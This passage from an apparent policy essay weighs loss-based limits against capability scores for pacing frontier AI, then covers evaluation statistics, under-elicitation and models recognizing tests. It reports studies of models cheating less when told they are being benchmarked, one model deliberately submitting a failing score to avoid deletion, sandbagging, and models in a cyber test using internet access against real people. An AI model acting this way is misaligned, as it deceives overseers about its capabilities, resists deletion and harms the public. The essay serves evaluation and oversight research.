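The comparison with IQ raises an old argument from psychometrics. Brock (2026), in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, quotes the psychologist Edwin Boring, who wrote in 1923 that "intelligence is what the tests test." Brock doubts that intelligence is a quantity at all. Regulators could leave that question open if perplexity reliably predicted what a model can do, and Anthropic's reply was mostly about whether it does.

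### Anthropic's figures

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published on December 4, presents Anthropic's loss curve. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, welcomed OpenAI's disclosure and the idea of shared measures, but argued against basing a limit on loss. The curve runs from the first Claude model to three internal models from August, September and November 2026. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that the November model has a much lower loss than earlier models and scores well above Fable 5.2 on overall capability.

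Loss falls over time at both companies, but each measures it on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable. Kaplan therefore compared models within each company, using Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives the results:

| AI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
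|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Claude models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 |

GPT-4o and o3 have practically the same loss but are 22 points apart, largely because of RL. A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Kaplan concludes that loss can indicate a model's likely minimum capability, but not its maximum. A model with a very low loss is probably capable, but one with a higher loss may be just as capable after more RL, so the fact that it hasn't reached the limit doesn't show that it is safe.

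Kaplan's second objection is that loss is easy to game. Companies usually want their models to look as capable as possible, but this limit would give them a reason to make their models predict the test text a little worse. If the test used computer code, a company could leave some code out of pretraining and train the model on it later.

The choice of tokens also affects the result. In the four-word example, the negative logarithms add up to 4.61. If another model split the same words into six tokens and assigned the whole phrase the same probability, its log-perplexity per token would be 4.61/6, or 0.77. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so its models would look much closer to a common limit than they are. Dividing by the number of characters instead would remove this difference.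 The companies would still need a common test text, and OpenAI can hardly share its code with competitors. A public text could leak into the training data, but this would lower a model's loss, so companies under a limit would at least have a reason to keep it out.

The third objection is that a limit on loss would give companies a reason to use smaller pretrained models and put more effort into RL. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that RL has its own alignment problems, and that companies could also spend the time finding better training methods. The limit might therefore produce equally capable models that are harder to trust. The reliability paradox gives researchers a similarly perverse incentive.

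These objections are strongest against a limit on loss alone, and Pachocki's proposal refers to perplexity "and other measurements." But it doesn't specify the others, and people may remember only the perplexity limit, just as they remembered Hu and Bentler's cutoffs but forgot the advice to use two fit indices together.

### Why a simple number is still attractive

Perplexity reflects improvements in algorithms that a compute threshold misses. For this reason, one METR employee, speaking personally in a comment that thezvi quotes, considered it a much better basis for pacing than compute alone. Ajeya Cotra, also of METR, called perplexity a natural measure for setting limits.

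Loss is also still falling as models improve, so it has remained informative, unlike many benchmarks. Understanding AI, a newsletter, reports that scores on MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions, rose from 43.9% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 90.2% for GPT-4.1 in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a score much above 93% is impossible without cheating. A limit based on MMLU would soon have become useless.

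Loss is also available early and, as Kaplan acknowledges, can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. A company could therefore strengthen security before RL adds the most dangerous abilities. An auditor with the pretrained model and a suitable text could also recalculate the loss without reading any internal documents.

A fuller assessment is much harder for outsiders to check. When METR studied the pace of research at Anthropic, much of the evidence that the company later redacted had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were very unsure how to combine it. Two auditors could easily reach different conclusions from such material, whereas they should get the same loss if they use a fixed text and a fixed formula.

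But agreement between auditors shows only that a measure is reliable, not that it is valid. Two auditors could agree to three decimal places that GPT-4o and o3 have the same loss without learning anything about how the models differ.

### Combining measures, or using one as a trigger

According to Faisal, Kaplan would replace a single loss limit with three kinds of measurement. The first is an overall capability score taken after RL, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index. The second is a set of direct tests of whether a model can evade safety monitors, and the third is how much AI is speeding up AI research. Independent auditors inside the companies would verify the results. These measures are closer to Anthropic's main worry, AI that improves itself without human oversight, but estimates of the third at Anthropic ranged from 1.1 to 2.9.

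Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* had already proposed tracking how much AI research AI does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company allocates its computing power. Only the first clearly matches Kaplan's list. If the measures keep changing, outsiders will find it hard to follow any of them over time, and companies will have more chances to emphasize whichever looks best.

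Any combination also needs a rule for what happens when the measures disagree. Toh and Jain would place a system in the highest risk tier that any of their criteria indicates. Suppose three independent measures each miss 30% of dangerous models and wrongly flag 10% of harmless ones:

| Rule for raising an alarm | Dangerous models missed | Harmless models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Any one measure is over its limit | 3% | 27% |
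| All three are over their limits | 66% | 0.1% |

Measures are not independent in practice, so the first rule would usually miss more than 3%. Limits on compute and loss could both miss the same model if its capabilities came from efficient RL, just as RMSEA and CFI can share an error because both are calculated from χ². Adding a compute limit to a loss limit would therefore help less than adding a capability score.

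Capability scores are uncertain. Epoch AI gave Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with an interval from about 151.5 to 158.4. If the limit were 155, nobody could tell from this result whether the model had crossed it.

That uncertainty matters less if crossing the threshold only leads to a fuller assessment. A false positive then results in an investigation instead of a halted project, so regulators can set the threshold cautiously. The EU's compute presumption already works somewhat like this. For the four OpenAI models above, a trigger at a loss below 0.89 or a capability score of at least 140 would flag GPT-4.5, o1 and o3, but not GPT-4o. This is only an illustration, because it is easy to choose numbers that work for models whose results are already known.

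A policy could also require a new assessment whenever a company's loss on its own test falls by a set amount. This avoids comparisons between companies, and thezvi likewise thinks the path within one model family matters most at first. If the amount were 0.03, OpenAI would have needed an assessment about every 16 months at its old rate of progress and about every 10 weeks now. Because RL hardly changes loss, the policy would also have to require assessments at fixed intervals.

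Anthropic has adopted a limit that doesn't depend on a capability score. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). An auditor can check the dates, but someone still has to decide which models count and whether two weeks is long enough to find a problem.

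## When a low test score does not show low capability

A company that concludes its AI model is below a capability threshold usually relies on low test scores. A low score may mean that the model is weak, but it may also mean that the evaluators made too few attempts or didn't bring out the model's best performance, or that the model recognized the test and held back. High scores can mislead too, as they did on Anthropic's virology questions, but evaluators usually do more testing after a high score and often stop after a low one.

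### No successes in 20 attempts

Suppose evaluators give a model the same hacking task 20 times and it always fails. If its true success rate is p, the chance of 20 independent failures is (1 − p)²⁰. That chance drops to 5% when p is about 14%, so at 95% confidence the true rate could still be as high as 14%. After n attempts without a success, the limit is:

p_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is roughly 3/n, so halving the limit takes about twice as many attempts:

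| Attempts, all failed | Highest plausible success rate | Chance of this result if the true rate is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 60% |
| 20 | 14% | 36% |
| 50 | 6% | 8% |
| 100 | 3% | 0.6% |
| 300 | 1% | Almost zero |

*Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, recommends running each test several times. To turn the results into a capability level, Irregular suggests choosing a success rate in advance, such as 10%, and finding the difficulty at which the model's success falls to that rate. Twenty attempts are too few to rule out a 10% success rate, because a model with that true rate would fail all 20 about 12% of the time. Ruling it out at 95% confidence takes 29 straight failures.

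Scoring partial progress gets more information out of each attempt. Claude Opus 4.5 never fully completed AISI's 32-step network in 15 attempts, while GPT-5.5 did so twice in ten. If the two models were equally good, both completions would still come from GPT-5.5 about 15% of the time. GPT-5.5 also completed twice as many steps on average, which points to a much clearer difference.

These calculations assume independent attempts. If evaluators run ten attempts on each of ten tasks, and results on the same task have a correlation of .50, the 100 attempts estimate the model's overall success rate only about as precisely as 18 independent ones would. A report that gives only the total number of attempts makes the result look more precise than it is.

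### How much better elicitation can add

A success rate per attempt can also understate what a persistent user could do. A model that succeeds 2% of the time has an 87% chance (1 − .98¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts. Yet a test with 20 attempts would produce no successes about two thirds of the time.

How much this matters depends on the task. Someone trying to break into a computer may see at once whether an attempt worked, and can discard failures with little effort. In a laboratory, each failure may take weeks and use up materials. The 2% could also be an average over 50 tasks. The model might always solve one and never solve the others, in which case more attempts would not help.

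Evaluators have often neglected even basic techniques. Anthropic disclosed in *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) that some of its tests might have produced slightly better scores with chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering, or best-of-N, in which evaluators generate several answers and keep the best. A member of the company's stress-testing team was blunter in a comment on the forum post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, calling the under-elicitation "significant". Both Anthropic and the team member said the models were far enough from the thresholds to make up for it.

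That defense may well have been right in 2024, when models were much weaker. But it relied on tests that Anthropic knew had underestimated its models, so it needed an estimate of how much scores would rise with better elicitation.

A recent study suggests that prompts alone can matter a lot. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to sort transcripts into tests and real use. Earlier researchers had asked every model the same five questions, which they had chosen because they worked well for GPT-4.1. Li and colleagues instead used a fifth of the transcripts to choose up to five questions for each model from a list of 20.

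They scored the models by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives .50 and perfect sorting gives 1. Some models scored up to .08 too low with the fixed questions, while GPT-5.4 did about equally well with either set. The 12 models ranged from .76 to .89, so a poor choice of questions could lower a model's score by more than half the difference between the best and the worst. Better questions might raise scores on a weapons task by more or less than this.

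Added training can raise a model's score much more. Reinforcement learning accounts for most of the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 on the version of the Epoch Capabilities Index that Kaplan used. Evaluators can't repeat a training program of that size for every test, but someone who steals a model's weights could train the model further.

A low score can also come from refusals. A model that declines to answer a question about pathogens gets no more credit than one that doesn't know the answer. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) therefore advises evaluators to distinguish safety refusals from limits on capability.

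### How often models recognize tests

Models released in 2026 often recognize tests, but published recognition rates measure different things. Some researchers ask a model whether it is looking at a test, some count how often it mentions one unprompted, and others examine its internal signals.

Li and colleagues used the direct approach on 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with an AUROC of .89, and the newest model from each of the three leading companies beat its predecessors. They treat these results as an upper bound on how well models recognize tests unprompted, since a model that can't identify a test when asked is unlikely to do so spontaneously. This assumes that the models answer honestly, which Li and colleagues did not check.

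Whether a model identifies a transcript as a test also depends on what it is asked. When asked about the motive behind transcripts from two sets of tests built from realistic programming and office work, GPT-5.4 almost always said it was to get a practical task done. When asked where the same transcripts came from, it usually said a test. Among the real transcripts, every model judged those written by Claude Opus 4.5 the most like real use. Which model wrote them explained about 11% of the variation in their scores.

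A model that can identify a test when asked may not have been thinking about it while working. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) makes this objection to the whole method of asking models whether they are being tested. Counting a model's spontaneous remarks about being tested avoids the problem but misses any recognition that the model doesn't mention.

*Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy institute IAPS, cites AISI results showing that how often a model recognizes tests can differ widely from how often it says so. Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed that it knew in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. Anyone who counted only disclosures would have thought that test recognition had fallen sharply. Interpreting the 80% also requires knowing the share of real conversations that the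 model mistook for tests, since a model that called everything a test would score 100%.

The same caution applies to GPT-5.6 Sol. The news site Forkast reports that Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior, found that the model mentioned an alignment test in 16% of samples. The figure was 43% for an earlier version of GPT-5.5. The later model may have recognized fewer tests, or it may have mentioned fewer of those it recognized.

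In its June 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic called rates of test recognition "significant, and not always verbalized." *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that, for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had an investigator review transcripts of automated behavior tests using tools that read a model's internal signals. A judge then scored each transcript from 1 to 10, with 6 or more meaning that the signals connected recognition of the test to a specific choice the model made.

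| AI model | Transcripts scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |

This 43% can't be compared with the 43% for GPT-5.5, which counts remarks. The measure here comes closest to what a regulator would want to know, because it includes an effect on what the model did. But cheema complains that Anthropic says little about whether recognition made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

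### What recognition does to a score

A model that recognizes a capability test can still get an accurate score if it tries to do well. Candidates for a medical license also know they are being tested, and examiners want them to try their best. Recognition is a bigger problem in tests of conduct, where evaluators want to know what the model does when it doesn't expect to be graded.

The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they think they are being tested. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites research in which only five of 25 models complied with requests at rates that differed by more than 1% depending on whether they thought they were being observed. It also cites findings that models are more sensitive to safety tests than to capability tests, and that mentioning a test had little effect on what a model did.

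Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models behaved in safety tests and in similar real situations. The tests were long tasks in which a model came across a warning, restriction or obstacle and had to decide what to do. All six models did worse in the tests, so these tests were more likely to raise a false alarm than to give false reassurance.

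Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference to its results, but telling it what the test was for changed them substantially. The results moved in one direction if the stated purpose was correct and in the other if it was wrong. The gap was largest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrong.

This may explain a result that seems to contradict it. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) ran two models on a task that tempts them to cheat, with and without an added line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behavior. With the line, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The line revealed both that the task was a test and part of the test's purpose. The result comes from a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative, but it suggests that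 two versions of a model released about two months apart can respond very differently to the same information.

The main worry for a capability threshold is sandbagging, or deliberately scoring below one's ability. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a law firm's summary of AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, says that models could sandbag when prompted to, but that AISI had no evidence yet that they did so spontaneously. IAPS describes a test in which a model worked out the correct answers and then submitted a failing score to avoid deletion, although nobody had told it to preserve itself. Because the test included the threat of deletion, it shows that this behavior is possible, but not that it is common in ordinary capability tests.

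If a model did hold back, more attempts would only give a more precise estimate of its lowered score, much as a large sample can make a wrong statistical model pass an RMSEA cutoff more consistently when its items are poor. Evaluators would need a separate method to detect that it was holding back. UK AISI published a comparison of ten such methods in December 2025.

### What the remedies cost

Reporting uncertainty is the cheapest remedy. A company can publish the number of attempts and the highest success rate consistent with the results at almost no cost. Narrowing the range of plausible success rates costs more because it takes more data. A company may be able to afford another 80 attempts at a computer task, but it often can't afford to add hundreds of people to a laboratory trial. A confidence interval also doesn't account for weak prompts or a model that deliberately underperforms.

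A minimum elicitation effort would deal with the first of these. A policy could require evaluators to use standard techniques, turn off refusals, and record the tools, attempts and computing power they used. The results for prompts suggest this would help with some models and not others. It also takes staff time, and a list of required techniques soon goes out of date. The Frontier Model Forum recommends consistent prompting when comparing models, but Li and colleagues got the best results by choosing questions for each model. Running both versions would resolve this conflict but require more testing.

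A safety margin can allow for the gains a company might have missed through weak elicitation, if someone can estimate them. Suppose a capability threshold corresponds to a 50% success rate, and a company thinks better elicitation would add 10 percentage points to a model's score. A model at the threshold would then succeed in about 40% of the company's attempts. If the company ran 20 attempts and set an alert at four or more successes, it would miss that model less than 2% of the time, but it would also flag a much weaker model that succeeds in 20% of attempts about 59% of the time. With 200 attempts, the company could set the alert at 34% and almost never flag the weaker model, while still missing the stronger one less than 5% of the time. But running more attempts can't show whether 10 points was the right allowance.

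Margins in safeguards have a similar drawback. Anthropic chose a wider margin for Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards because the model had become more capable, and accepted that the safeguards would block some harmless requests.

Outside evaluators can find mistakes that a company has missed or does not want to look for. METR, for example, discovered that Anthropic had counted a missing survey response as a negative answer. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that METR's test results agreed with its own assessment of automated research. Such agreement is stronger evidence if the outside evaluators chose their own tests and elicitation methods.

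The timing of outside evaluators' access also matters. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version of a model could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face breach, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo wants outside evaluators to have the same access as employees, though it stands to gain work from such arrangements.

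OpenAI has begun to try this. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will spend four months inside OpenAI, studying models during training, testing and internal use, and may publicly explain the limits of their work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture behavior such as deception. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the agreements with four assessors but argues that they provide less than the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised. The pilots started in November, so there is little evidence yet about their results. They also expose company secrets to more people and take up the time of scarce experts.

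Realistic tests carry their own risk. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute gave models internet access during a cyber test to match the tools an attacker would have, and that in a few runs the models used it to act against real people. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests, then tightened internet access, added live monitoring, and resumed most of its testing around October 1. These controls protect the public, but they may also lower scores if they take away tools that a real attacker would have.

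Developers can make tests harder to recognize by using material from real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes how a company can take past conversations, remove identifying details and have a new model continue them before its release. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists this method alongside monitoring during training and use. The method should work best for everyday conduct. Few ordinary users try to build a weapon, so replaying their conversations would reveal little about whether a model could help with one.

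Testing a model again after release lets evaluators use techniques that nobody had thought of earlier. According to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*, AISI tests leading models both before and after deployment. A model that succeeds on 10% of attempts has about a 12% chance of failing all 20 attempts in one test, but only about a 1.5% chance of doing so in two tests if the attempts are independent. Repeating the test with the same weak prompts would help much less, because both tests would miss the capability for the same reason. A late discovery is also less useful if the developer has published the model's weights, because the developer can add safeguards to its own service but can't take back the copies.
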